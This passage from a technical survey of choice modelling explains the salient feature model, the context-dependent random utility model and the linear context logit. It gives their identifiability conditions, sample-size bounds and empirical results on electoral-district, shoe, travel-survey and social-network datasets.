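Once the analyst has fixed the selection function $\tau$, they only have to estimate the weights $\theta$. For each pair, let $z_{ij}$ be the vector of feature differences $y_{ik} - y_{jk}$, with zeros for the features that $\tau$ leaves out. The utility gap is $\theta^\top z_{ij}$, and the model is an ordinary logistic regression on $z_{ij}$. This vector is (2, 0, 0) for A and B, (0, 2, 0) for B and C, and (0, 0, −2) for A and C.

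Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\theta^\top z_\ell}\big) - r_\ell\, \theta^\top z_\ell\Big],$$

where $z_\ell$ is the row for comparison $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is 1 if the person chose the first item and 0 otherwise. The matrix of second derivatives is $\sum_\ell p_\ell (1-p_\ell)\, z_\ell z_\ell^\top$, where $p_\ell$ is the model's probability of the first item. Along any direction $v$ the curvature is $\sum_\ell p_\ell(1-p_\ell)(v^\top z_\ell)^2$, which is never negative. The function is therefore convex, so it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. Most models of context effects lack this property, and it would disappear here too if the analyst had to estimate $\tau$ along with the weights.

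The model for the flats example can be fitted by hand. A 93% share for A over B implies a utility gap of about 2.6. The two flats differ by 2 in size, so the weight on size is about 1.3. The other two pairs give the other two weights in the same way. The weights give the ranking A, B, C, so the model recovers a consistent ranking from cyclic choices. A conditional logit cannot represent the cycle. Fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, it would predict that people choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 51%, and A over C 53%.

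Because the model describes items by their features, it can also predict choices between items that are not in the data. The context models that learn separate parameters for each item cannot do this.

### When the data determine the weights

The weights are identifiable if no two different sets of weights give the same choice probabilities for every pair. Bower and Balzano prove that this is true exactly when

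$$\operatorname{span}\{z_{ij} : \text{all pairs } i, j\} = \mathbb{R}^d .$$

In words, any change to the weights must alter the utility gap of at least one pair.

Feature selection can make the weights identifiable, as the flats show. Each flat's three scores add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights leaves every full-feature utility unchanged. A conditional logit therefore couldn't determine the weights from any number of comparisons of these flats. Under the top-1 rule, the rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −2) are linearly independent, so the weights are identifiable.

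Feature selection can also make the true ranking harder to learn. If a feature never stands out in any pair, the choices contain no information about its weight, even though the true ranking depends on it.

### How many comparisons are enough

The main theorem gives a number of comparisons that is enough to estimate the weights well. It assumes that each comparison involves a pair drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs, and that the answers are independent. The result depends on a few properties of the items and the selection function:

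- $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$, the average of $z_{ij} z_{ij}^\top$ over all pairs. It measures how much a typical comparison reveals about the combination of weights that is hardest to learn, and it is above zero exactly when the weights are identifiable.
- $b$ is the largest utility gap in any pair, counting selected features only.
- $\beta$ is the largest difference on any one selected feature.
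- $\eta$ and $\zeta$ measure how far individual pairs depart from the average $M$.

Let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability of failure, let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be fixed constants, and write $G$ for $\beta\,(\beta d + \sqrt{d})\,\log(4d/\delta)$, which grows roughly like $d \log d$. If $\lambda > 0$ and the number of comparisons $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \max\left\{ C_1 G,\;\; C_2\,\frac{\eta + \lambda\zeta}{\lambda^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta} \right\},$$

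then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 = O\left( \frac{e^{b}}{\lambda} \sqrt{\frac{G}{m}} \right).$$

The estimate is the best fit among weights that keep every utility gap within $b$. Quadrupling the data halves the bound on the error. The bound includes the factor $e^b$ because large utility gaps are hard to measure. The item with higher utility is chosen 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.3% when it is 5, so telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons.

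In the favourable case, $\lambda$ and the other quantities stay constant as the number of features $d$ grows, and a number of comparisons proportional to $d \log d$ keeps the error bounded. But $\lambda$ cannot stay constant if people use only one feature per pair. Each $z_{ij}$ then has a single non-zero entry, so $M$ is diagonal. Its $k$th diagonal entry is the share of pairs that feature $k$ decides, multiplied by the average squared difference in that feature across those pairs. The shares add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/d$, and $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

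Substituting $\lambda = 1/d$ into the bound gives a requirement of $d^3 \log d$. Bower and Balzano lower this to $d^2 \log d$ when each feature determines the outcome for about the same number of pairs. Each feature then affects only about $1/d$ of the comparisons, so the random error in its weight has a smaller variance than the general theorem allows for.

A rough count gives the same two results. The total squared error is summed over $d$ weights, so to keep it bounded, the squared error for each weight must be about $1/d$. This takes about $d$ comparisons that depend on that weight. If every comparison depends on all the weights, the same $d$ comparisons can be used to estimate all of them, but if each comparison depends on only one weight, every weight needs its own $d$ comparisons, for a total of $d^2$. The logarithm accounts for the risk that one of the many estimates is unusually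 bad.

With 27 features, the one-feature case therefore needs about 27 times as many comparisons as the favourable case, ignoring constants. If some feature decides only 1% of pairs, 99 in 100 comparisons give no information about its weight, so even more are needed. The theorem shows that these numbers of comparisons are enough, but not that fewer would fail.

A further result concerns the number of comparisons needed to order every pair of items correctly. This number grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap in full-feature utility, because the estimates must be accurate enough to detect that gap. Among the flats, the smallest gap is 0.1, between B and C, and the next is 0.4. By this scaling, an analyst who could accept B and C in the wrong order would need only a sixteenth as many comparisons.

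Bower and Balzano checked the theory on simulated data with 100 items, 10 features and the top-1 rule. As the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 51,200, the error in the weights fell at the rate the theorem predicts and stayed well below the bound. The error of a conditional logit did not improve with more data. This confirms the mathematics, but only real data can show whether people choose this way, because the simulated choices came from the salient feature model itself.

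### The compactness of electoral districts

Many American states require electoral districts to be compact, to guard against boundaries drawn for political advantage, but their laws rarely define the term. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, aimed to measure what people mean by it. They first asked 40 online respondents which district was more compact in each of 20 pairs. Any two respondents agreed on only 54% of the pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 65% of the time.

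Other respondents ranked 100 districts at once, including the 40 from the pairs. On the original 20 pairs, different respondents' rankings agreed 75% of the time, and rankings by the same respondent two weeks apart agreed 88% of the time.

Kaufman and colleagues suggested four reasons why rankings might work better than pairwise comparisons. People are good at seeing the big picture, they find ranking more engaging than a long series of pairs, and they get less tired because ranking takes less time. The fourth reason, which motivated the salient feature model, is that people may judge one pair by roundness and the next by length, whereas ranking encourages them to stick to a single standard.

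As modeled, the fourth reason does not explain the low agreement by itself. The top-$t$ rule selects the same features every time a pair comes up, so only noise can change a person's answer. The model also gives everyone the same weights, so two people should agree as often as one person agrees with herself. However, two people agreed 54% of the time, while one person agreed with herself 65% of the time. Some of that difference may come from people remembering their earlier answers, but it suggests that people also differ in how they judge compactness.

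#### Predicting rankings from pairs

Bower and Balzano trained their model on 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, from two groups of respondents who saw different districts. They then used the weights to rank other districts and compared the results with people's rankings. The data include 27 features of each district. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2020) define many such features in *Supplementary Appendix*. One is $4\pi$ times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which equals 1 for a circle and is lower for any other shape. Others count a district's prominent corners or measure its symmetry.

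The table gives the average Kendall tau between the model's ranking and each person's. Kendall tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.60 means agreement on 80% of pairs and 0.14 means agreement on 57%. Ranking SVM is another linear method, and RankNet uses a small neural network to compute a fixed utility from an item's features.

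| People who made the rankings | Salient feature model | Conditional logit | Ranking SVM | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 people, from students to judges | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 103 online workers | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Undergraduates, set 1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Undergraduates, set 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Undergraduates, set 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
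| Undergraduates, set 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Undergraduates, set 5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The salient feature model did better than the conditional logit on six of the seven test sets, averaging 0.35 to the logit's 0.21. However, the seven sets are not independent, because the same few undergraduates made the rankings in five of them and the first two contain the same districts.

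RankNet has no context effects, but it beat the conditional logit on every test set and closed about half of the average gap between the conditional logit and the salient feature model. Part of the conditional logit's weakness may therefore come from its assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features, rather than from its lack of context effects.

The best value of $t$ was 2, so the model compared each pair on just two of the 27 features. Bower and Balzano chose this value, and the settings of the rival models, by testing how well each version predicted another set of rankings from 13 online workers. An analyst who had only pairwise comparisons could not have tuned the models this way. Two of the features were never selected for any training pair, so the data contained no information about their weights.

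#### Violations of transitivity

The choices on pairs violated some of the conditions that a conditional logit implies. Among 48 triples of districts with data on all three pairs, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity, 3 violated the moderate condition, and none violated the weak one. The data thus contain no cycles like the one with the flats. Each pair has about 55 answers on average, so a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and some of the 17 violations could be due to chance.

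Bower and Balzano illustrate the violations with three districts. Respondents always chose A over B, chose B over C 67% of the time, and chose A over C 70% of the time. Strong transitivity would require them to always choose A over C as well. But differences between people could produce these numbers without any context effect. If 67% of people rank the districts A-B-C, 3% rank them A-C-B, and 30% rank them C-A-B, then everyone puts A above B, 67% put B above C, and 70% put A above C.

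A comparison more relevant to the model uses the twenty pairs of districts that appeared in both the pairwise and the ranking data. In four of them, most people chose one district in the pairwise comparison, but most people ranked the other higher. The model predicts such reversals when the standout features favour the item that is worse overall, but different people supplied the two kinds of data.

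### The shoe data

The model showed no improvement on a second dataset, UT Zappos50K. Respondents saw pictures of two shoes and picked the one that was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Some pairs were easy to compare, such as a slipper and a high heel for comfort, and others were hard, such as two slippers. The dataset has about 2,700 to 2,900 pairs for each of the four attributes, and nearly 1,000 visual features that software extracted from the pictures.

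Bower and Balzano trained a model for each attribute and tested it on easy and hard pairs separately, which gave eight comparisons with the conditional logit. The salient feature model was one percentage point ahead in one, tied in three, and one or two points behind in four. Both models averaged about 77% on easy pairs and 59% on hard ones.

The selected value of $t$ also varied widely across ten random splits of the data. For comfort it ranged from 40 to 950, and the averages for the four attributes lay between 550 and 663. If people compared shoes on a few standout features, the selected values should have been small. They may have been larger because the features that software extracts from an image need not match anything people notice about a shoe.

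The dataset is also poorly suited to detecting context effects. About 93% of the shoes appear in only one comparison for a given attribute, and no three shoes have data on all three pairs, so nobody can check the choices for transitivity.

### Can the selection function be learned?

All these results depend on the analyst's choice of $\tau$. In simulations where people used one feature per pair, the error in the weights was very sensitive to the value of $t$ in the fitted model. When people used three features, fits with $t = 2$ and $t = 4$ were about equally good, and $t = 1$ was the worst. These tests varied only the number of features, so they did not cover other rules for selecting features, such as looking first at the ones people care about most.

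Learning $\tau$ from the choices would be hard. There are 351 ways to select two of 27 features, and a model with a separate selection for every pair of items could fit almost any data without predicting choices for new pairs. The effects of weights and selection are also hard to tell apart, because a feature that never affects choices may have zero weight or may never be selected. Bower and Balzano left the problem for future work, and later studies have taken other approaches to it.

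Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn how each person simplifies the features before comparing two options. They used data from people who decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. One participant treated any number of dependants above zero as roughly the same, and considered the years of life gained only for patients without dependants. In two studies with 15 and 40 participants, the method predicted 90% of choices on average, against 90% and 89% for logistic regression, so its advantage is more in explaining choices than in predicting them. However, the learned rules score each patient independently of the other, so they are not a selection function for pairs. The model therefore always yields a consistent ranking and could not reproduce the cycle with the flats.

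Another approach is to ask people which features they used. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to choose between two items and describe the features that mattered. They treat any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice, and create extra data by swapping the irrelevant features between the items and keeping the answer the same. For example, if someone picks one mushroom over another because of its colour and shape, she should still pick it if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped. In a user study, the additional questions did not significantly increase participants' effort.

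Such answers could supply $\tau$ directly for each pair, but Peng and colleagues use them differently. Their model has a single set of weights and no selection, so not mentioning a feature counts as evidence that it has little weight. Under the salient feature model, an unmentioned feature could matter a great deal but not stand out in that pair. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes asking a person about her priorities more generally, through text and structured questions, and using her answers to interpret all her comparisons.

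Measuring people's attention might avoid relying on what they report. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) combines such measurements with a Bradley-Terry model.

### Is the full ranking what people really prefer?

The model's other main assumption is that the ranking on all features is the true one and that choices between pairs distort it. Data on pairs alone cannot test this, because they don't contain the full-feature utilities. The district rankings offer some outside evidence, since weights estimated from the pairs predicted how other people ranked other districts, and predicted better when the model allowed for selection. Kaufman and colleagues also showed that people largely agree when they rank. Their model, trained on rankings from some groups, predicted another group's rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

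But agreement does not prove that a ranking uses all the features. Kaufman and colleagues argue that ranking helps because people settle on a single standard, which might leave some features out. The instructions may also have encouraged agreement. One version told respondents that they would do better the closer their rankings were to other people's, though in tests among people familiar with the subject, this and other optional passages made no difference to the rankings.

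The model's own logic also makes it difficult to treat a ranking as free from context. Bower and Balzano describe an extension to larger sets, in which the selection function picks the features that vary most across all the items on offer. A person who ranks 20 districts would then still use a subset of the features, though a different one from those she would use for pairs. The extension does not require the selection to grow to include every feature as the set gets larger.

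Some researchers rank items without assuming hidden utilities, using how often people choose each item over a randomly selected rival. For the flats, this gives A 52.5%, B 49.3% and C 48.2%. The order matches the true ranking, but the flats are nearly tied, and Bower and Balzano note that the two methods can produce different orders in other cases. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines the more basic question of when a single score for each item can represent people's pairwise preferences at all.

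It makes sense to look for one correct ranking of districts because the law assumes a shared standard of compactness. A renter choosing between flats A and C has no such standard to meet. The model predicts that 88% of renters will choose C. Under the model, this is a distortion because A has the higher utility when all features are counted. But renters may care more about the rent when the rents are far apart. This would lead to the same choices in every pair, and C would then be the flat that most of them want.

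## Models that learn how options influence one another

The salient feature model works only if the analyst knows in advance which features stand out. Two other models estimate the influence of the choice set from choice data. The context-dependent random utility model (CDM) learns how much each option's presence raises or lowers the utility of every other option. The linear context logit (LCL) learns how the average features of the choice set change the importance of each feature. Both keep the logit's exponential formula and need far fewer parameters than the universal logit.

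### From the universal logit to the CDM

The universal logit gives option $i$ a separate utility $u_i(C)$ in every choice set. Any such utilities can be written as a sum of contributions from the other options, an idea that Seshadri and colleagues trace to a 1985 article on market shares by Batsell and Polking:

$$u_i(C) = v_i + \sum_{j} v_{ij} + \sum_{j<k} v_{ijk} + \dots$$

Here $j$ and $k$ run over the options in $C$ other than $i$. The first term is the intrinsic value of $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is what the presence of $j$ adds to it. The next term, $v_{ijk}$, is what $j$ and $k$ add together beyond their separate contributions, and the sum continues up to the joint effect of all the other options. The model is the ordinary logit if it includes only the first term and the universal logit if it includes them all. The CDM keeps only the first term and the pairwise terms $v_{ij}$.

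The intrinsic values then turn out to be redundant. Within a choice set, $v_i$ equals the sum of all the options' intrinsic values minus the sum for the options other than $i$. The first of these sums is the same for every option, so it cancels. If $p_{ij}$ stands for $v_{ij} - v_j$, the choice probabilities become

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j \in C \setminus i} p_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k \in C} \exp\big(\sum_{j \in C \setminus k} p_{kj}\big)} .$$

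The number $p_{ij}$ is the pull of $j$ on $i$. If each option pulls equally on all the others, the model reduces to the logit. There are $n(n-1)$ pulls, and adding the same amount to all of them does not change the choice probabilities, which leaves $n(n-1)-1$ free parameters. With ten options, the model has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 for the logit and 4,097 for the universal logit.

In the road bike example of the attraction effect, bikes A and B each get half of the choices when there is no decoy. With the 10 kg decoy, the shares become 40% for A, 59% for B and 1% for the decoy. The CDM reproduces this if A and B have no pull on each other, the decoy's pull adds 0.39 to B's utility and nothing to A's, and the decoy's own utility is −3.69. The CDM can therefore violate regularity as well as IIA.

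### What the pairwise assumption rules out

With only three options in total, the CDM has five free parameters, the same number as the universal logit, and can match any set of choice probabilities. The classic experiments with two products and one decoy therefore cannot test the pairwise assumption. The two models first differ with four options, where the CDM has 11 parameters and the universal logit has 17.

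The pairwise assumption implies that effects on the odds multiply. In the bike example, the decoy changes the odds of B against A from 1:1 to about 1.5:1. If the shop adds a second decoy almost identical to the first, the CDM predicts odds of about 2.2:1. But the second decoy would probably add little, because buyers have already seen that B beats a similar bike. The model would need a three-way term to capture this. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that analysts can either take the assumption literally or treat it as an approximation that works reasonably well for small choice sets.

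Other researchers have arrived at similar models. *A Customer Choice Model with HALO Effect* (2018) starts from each product's appeal when the shop offers everything, then estimates how that appeal changes when each other product is missing.

### Target and context vectors

The number of pulls grows with the square of the number of options. For 120 options it is 14,280, more than many datasets could support. The low-rank CDM reduces the number by giving each option two short vectors of length $r$. The target vector $t_i$ describes how option $i$ responds to its company, the context vector $c_j$ describes how option $j$ affects others, and the pull is their product:

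$$p_{ij} = c_j^\top t_i .$$

This takes $2nr$ numbers, or 480 for 120 options and vectors of length two. It also lets the model estimate pulls between options that rarely appear together. If hotel guests react similarly to two resorts, the resorts have similar vectors, and data on one informs predictions about the other.

The utility of option $i$ is then $t_i$ multiplied by the sum of the other options' context vectors. This resembles Tversky and Simonson's model, in which the context changes the weights on a product's attributes. In their model, a researcher has to supply the attributes and the rule for changing the weights, whereas the low-rank CDM learns both from choices. But the learned attributes have no names, so an analyst has to guess what they mean.

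Fitting the full CDM is a convex problem, so a solver can find the best pulls. The low-rank version loses this guarantee because it multiplies two unknown vectors together. For the full CDM, Seshadri and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error of the estimated pulls shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of choices, provided that the data identify the pulls and none of them is too large.

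### Why choice sets of one size are not enough

Suppose an analyst has only choices from sets of three, and the train is more popular than the logit utilities of its rivals would suggest. Each other option might add 0.5 to the train's utility, or the train might take 1 away from the utility of each other option. Both explanations give the train an extra lead of 1 in a set of three, so no amount of data from such sets could distinguish them. But in a pair, the first gives an extra lead of 0.5 and the second gives 1, and in a set of four, the extra leads are 1.5 and 1.

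Seshadri and colleagues prove more generally that data from choice sets of a single size never identify the CDM, whatever the length of its vectors. The three options with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are an extreme case. Under IIA, these shares determine the choice probabilities for every pair of options, but under the CDM, the first option could lose to each of the others 89% of the time.

Two choice set sizes are enough to identify the full CDM if the data include every choice set of both sizes and at least one size is neither two nor $n$, the total number of options. Some datasets that don't meet this condition also identify the model. The exact condition is that a matrix built from the observed choice sets has rank $n(n-1)-1$, which an analyst can check for a particular dataset.

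A common remedy is to penalise large parameters, so the solver returns the smallest pulls that fit the data. This always gives a unique answer, but the penalty determines whatever the data cannot. With data on pairs alone, it sets $p_{ij}$ to half the log odds of $i$ over $j$. Suppose people follow a logit and choose one option over another 73% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. The true ratio stays at 2.7 when a third option is added, but the penalised CDM wrongly predicts a context effect that raises it to 4.5.

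Rankings avoid the problem by supplying choice sets of many sizes. A person who ranks ten items in effect chooses one from ten, then one from the remaining nine, and so on. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) models a ranking as a series of CDM choices of this kind. Its model predicted data ranging from races to ranked-choice voting much better than existing methods. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) applies the idea to school choice. In one version of its model, the schools already on a list, instead of those still available, influence which school comes next.

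### A test of IIA with fewer parameters

A likelihood-ratio test can compare the logit with the CDM because the logit is a special case of the CDM. The CDM has $n(n-2)$ more parameters, so for six options the test has 24 degrees of freedom. Testing the logit against the universal logit would involve 124 degrees of freedom.

Seshadri and colleagues simulated 1,000 growing datasets with six options for each of three kinds of behaviour: a logit, a CDM and an unrestricted set of choice probabilities. When the choices came from a logit, the CDM test at the 5% level rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. The universal logit test came close to that rate only with large datasets. When IIA was false, both tests rejected it almost every time, even with fairly small datasets. The CDM test also detected violations that did not follow the CDM's formula.

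This last result does not extend to every possible violation. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that a test reliable against all violations needs a number of choices at least proportional to the square root of $D$, the total size of the choice sets under study. With 20 options, $D$ is 380 if the choice sets are all the pairs. If they include every possible set, $D$ is more than ten million and roughly doubles with each further option. A practical test must therefore concentrate on some violations, as the CDM test does with pairwise effects, and may miss others.

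### The San Francisco surveys

Seshadri and colleagues applied the test to two surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area. One contains 5,029 choices of how to get to work, from up to six modes of transport. The other contains 3,157 choices of how to get to a shopping centre, from up to eight. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$.

They also fitted models to 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The low-rank CDM predicted better than the logit and mixed logit, regardless of the length of its vectors or the number of types in the mixture. The full CDM also predicted better than the logit and mixed logit but no better than the low-rank versions, so most of the useful information about the pulls fits into a few dimensions.

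*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the improvement on a different split of the same data. The table converts its results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the mode people chose.

| Survey | Logit | Full pairwise model, equivalent to the CDM |
|---|---|---|
| Trips to work | 39% | 44% |
| Trips to the shops | 18% | 21% |

The CDM's advantage over the mixed logit could arise even if tastes differ between people but are fixed for each person, because different people faced different choice sets in these surveys. Tomlinson and colleagues later examined this possibility by reanalysing both surveys.

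A second test used a task designed so that each choice depends on the other options. People saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach is the odd one out beside two mountains, but not beside a mountain and another beach, so no fixed utility for the beach could predict these choices. The data contain 3,355 choices covering 120 photographs. The low-rank CDM predicted held-out choices better than the logit and the mixed logit. The full CDM gave the chosen photograph a typical probability of 43%, against 33% for guessing. It did clearly worse than the low-rank version because it had over four parameters for every choice, too many to estimate well from this much data.

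Similar photographs had similar learned vectors, and most photographs had a negative effect on copies of themselves, so adding a second beach makes both less likely to be picked. The test confirms that the CDM can recover a strong dependence on context when one exists. It does not show whether people's preferences depend on context, because the question was about how the photographs compared with one another.

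### The linear context logit

The CDM's parameters are tied to particular options, so it cannot make predictions about a new hotel. The LCL of Tomlinson and Benson avoids this problem by using features. It modifies the conditional logit by changing the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + F(C)$, where $F(C)$ depends on the choice set $C$.

The function $F$ could be anything, so Tomlinson and Benson simplify it. They assume that each option contributes separately to the change, that each contribution is diluted in a larger set, and that it depends linearly on the option's features. The change in weights is then a matrix $A$ multiplied by $\bar{y}_C$, the average feature vector of the choice set:

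$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big([\theta + A\bar{y}_C]^\top y_i\big)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\big([\theta + A\bar{y}_C]^\top y_j\big)} .$$

The entry $A_{pq}$ is the effect of feature $q$ on the weight of feature $p$. If it is positive, people give more weight to $p$ when the options have high values of $q$. With $d$ features, the model has $d^2 + d$ parameters, however many options there are. If $A$ is zero, the model is the conditional logit.

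#### A choice of restaurants

Tomlinson and Benson illustrate the model with four restaurants, scored on price, speed of service and wine selection, with zero as the average.

| Restaurant | Price | Speed | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Quick Taco | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The diner's basic weights are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. The matrix $A$ has only two non-zero entries. Each extra point of average price lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1. The formula then gives these predictions:

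| Choice set | Average price | Weights on price, speed, wine | LCL prediction | Prediction with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express, Quick Taco | −1 | −1, 2, 0 | Burger Express, 88% | Burger Express, 88% |
| Burger Express, Steak Deluxe | 0 | −1, 1, 1 | Burger Express, 88% | Burger Express, 88% |
| Steak Deluxe, Château Caviar | 1 | −1, 0, 2 | Château Caviar, 88% | Steak Deluxe, 88% |

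In the first set, the context changes the weights but not the prediction, because Burger Express is one point ahead on both speed and wine. In the third set, the context reverses the prediction because, among expensive restaurants, the diner stops caring about Château Caviar's slow service and cares more about its wine.

Adding Burger Express to the third set lowers the average price to 1/3. The weight on speed rises to 0.67 and the weight on wine falls to 1.33. Burger Express gets 56% of the choices, Steak Deluxe 29% and Château Caviar 15%. Adding Burger Express therefore raises Steak Deluxe's share from 12% to 29%, so the LCL can also violate regularity.

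#### Sums and averages

The CDM adds up the influences of the other options, while the LCL averages them. This difference matters when a model predicts choices from sets larger than those in its training data. In a hypothetical city, half of all travellers always take the train and the rest divide equally among identical buses. The table shows the train's predicted share as the city adds buses. The logit matches the case with one bus, and the other two models match the cases with one and two buses. The LCL uses a single feature, which is 1 for a bus and 0 for the train.

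| Number of buses | Actual share of the train | Logit | CDM | LCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 57% | 49% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 98% | 35% |

In the CDM, every additional bus doubles the odds of the train against any one bus, so the train ends up with nearly all the travellers. The LCL does better because the average changes less with each bus added, but it too eventually goes wrong. The single entry in $A$ is negative here because a higher share of buses makes being a bus less attractive. Tomlinson and Benson point out that negative entries on the diagonal of $A$ fit the similarity effect and positive ones fit the attraction effect.

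### Fitting the LCL

The average features of each choice set are known, so the utilities are linear in the unknown $\theta$ and $A$:

$$[\theta + A\bar{y}_C]^\top y_i = \sum_p \theta_p\, y_{ip} + \sum_{p,q} A_{pq}\, y_{ip}\, \bar{y}_{Cq} .$$

The LCL is therefore a conditional logit with $d^2$ extra features, each of which multiplies one feature of the option by the average of one feature over the choice set. Fitting it is a convex problem, as it is for the conditional logit.

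Tomlinson and Benson prove that a dataset identifies the parameters exactly when

$$\operatorname{span}\left\{ \begin{bmatrix} \bar{y}_C \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \otimes (y_i - \bar{y}_C) : C \text{ in the data},\ i \in C \right\} = \mathbb{R}^{d^2+d},$$

where $\otimes$ stands for the vector of all products of an entry on the left with an entry on the right. The condition has two parts in practice. The options within choice sets must differ enough to reveal the weights that people use there. The averages must also differ enough between sets to reveal how the weights change. With one feature, two sets with different averages are enough if each contains two different options. With $d$ features, the data need at least $d+1$ sets whose averages do not all lie in a common plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. The three pairs of restaurants above could therefore never identify all 12 parameters.

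Unlike the CDM, the LCL can be identifiable from pairs alone. But its parameters then partly lose their meaning as context effects. For options $i$ and $j$, the utility gap works out as

$$\theta^\top (y_i - y_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y_i^\top A y_i - y_j^\top A y_j\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y_i^\top A y_j - y_j^\top A y_i\big) .$$

The middle term is the difference between two fixed values, one for each option, that involve squares and products of features. It describes a curved utility, such as one in which the tenth extra kilometre of range matters less than the first, and does not depend on context. Only the last term depends on how the options combine, and it is zero whenever $A$ is symmetric, which is always the case with a single feature. An LCL may therefore beat the conditional logit on pairs only because utility is nonlinear in the features.

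### The decomposed version

In the LCL, each feature has one basic weight, which applies when all the averages are zero. Tomlinson and Benson found this too restrictive for some data. They sorted choices on the forum MathOverflow into groups with similar averages and fitted a separate conditional logit to each group. The weight on one feature changed roughly linearly with each of two averages, but the two lines gave different weights at zero.

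The decomposed linear context logit (DLCL) gives each feature's influence its own line. It has $d$ components, and component $k$ responds only to the average of feature $k$:

$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \pi_k \frac{\exp\big([B_k + A_k\,\bar{y}_{Ck}]^\top y_i\big)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\big([B_k + A_k\,\bar{y}_{Ck}]^\top y_j\big)} .$$

$B_k$ contains the weights when that average is zero, $A_k$ contains their slopes, and $\pi_k$ is the share of component $k$. The model has $2d^2 + d$ parameters, and fitting it is no longer a convex problem.

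Expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures, breaks the problem into convex parts. It starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each component produced each recorded choice. It then refits each component, weighting the choices by these probabilities, updates each component's share of the mixture, and repeats. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the process may stop at a local optimum. Expectation-maximization found a better fit than ordinary gradient descent on 18 of 22 datasets.

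The formula can mean either that every person combines all the components, or that the population contains $d$ types of people, with each type responding to a different feature. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from the choices which is correct.

### Results on twenty datasets

Tomlinson and Benson tested the models on seven general datasets and thirteen from social networks. The general ones cover sushi, hotel bookings on Expedia, three surveys about cars, and the comparisons of electoral districts, used once with all 27 features and once with six.

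The network datasets in Tomlinson and Benson's study come from emails, text messages, online forums, links between Reddit communities and ratings of trust between Bitcoin traders. They record when one user contacts a friend of a friend. The choice set contains the friend's contacts whom the user has not yet contacted. Each has six features, including popularity, the number of shared contacts and how recently the person was active.

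In likelihood-ratio tests at the 0.001 level, the LCL fitted significantly better than the conditional logit on all thirteen network datasets and four of the seven general ones: sushi, Expedia, alternative-fuel cars and the districts with six features. It showed no significant improvement on the other two car surveys or on the districts with 27 features. The two results for districts come from the same 5,376 comparisons. With 27 features, the LCL has 729 extra parameters, and the improvement in fit was no larger than chance would produce with so many. The improvement with six features is hard to interpret because the data consist of pairs and a curved utility could also explain it.

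A significant effect can still be very small. The table shows how much the LCL raised the typical probability of the actual choice when fitted to all the data. It also gives each model's mean relative rank on held-out data. This measure is 0 if the model always ranks the actual choice first and 1 if it always ranks it last.

| Dataset | Choices | Rise in typical probability | Mean relative rank, conditional logit | Mean relative rank, LCL |
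|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative-fuel cars | 4,654 | 15% | 0.294 | 0.266 |
| Districts, six features | 5,376 | 3% | 0.401 | 0.376 |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 1% | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Expedia hotels | 276,593 | 0.7% | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| MathOverflow | 137,455 | 16% | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 12,750 | 7% | 0.189 | 0.144 |
| Facebook wall posts | 68,776 | 3% | 0.218 | 0.204 |

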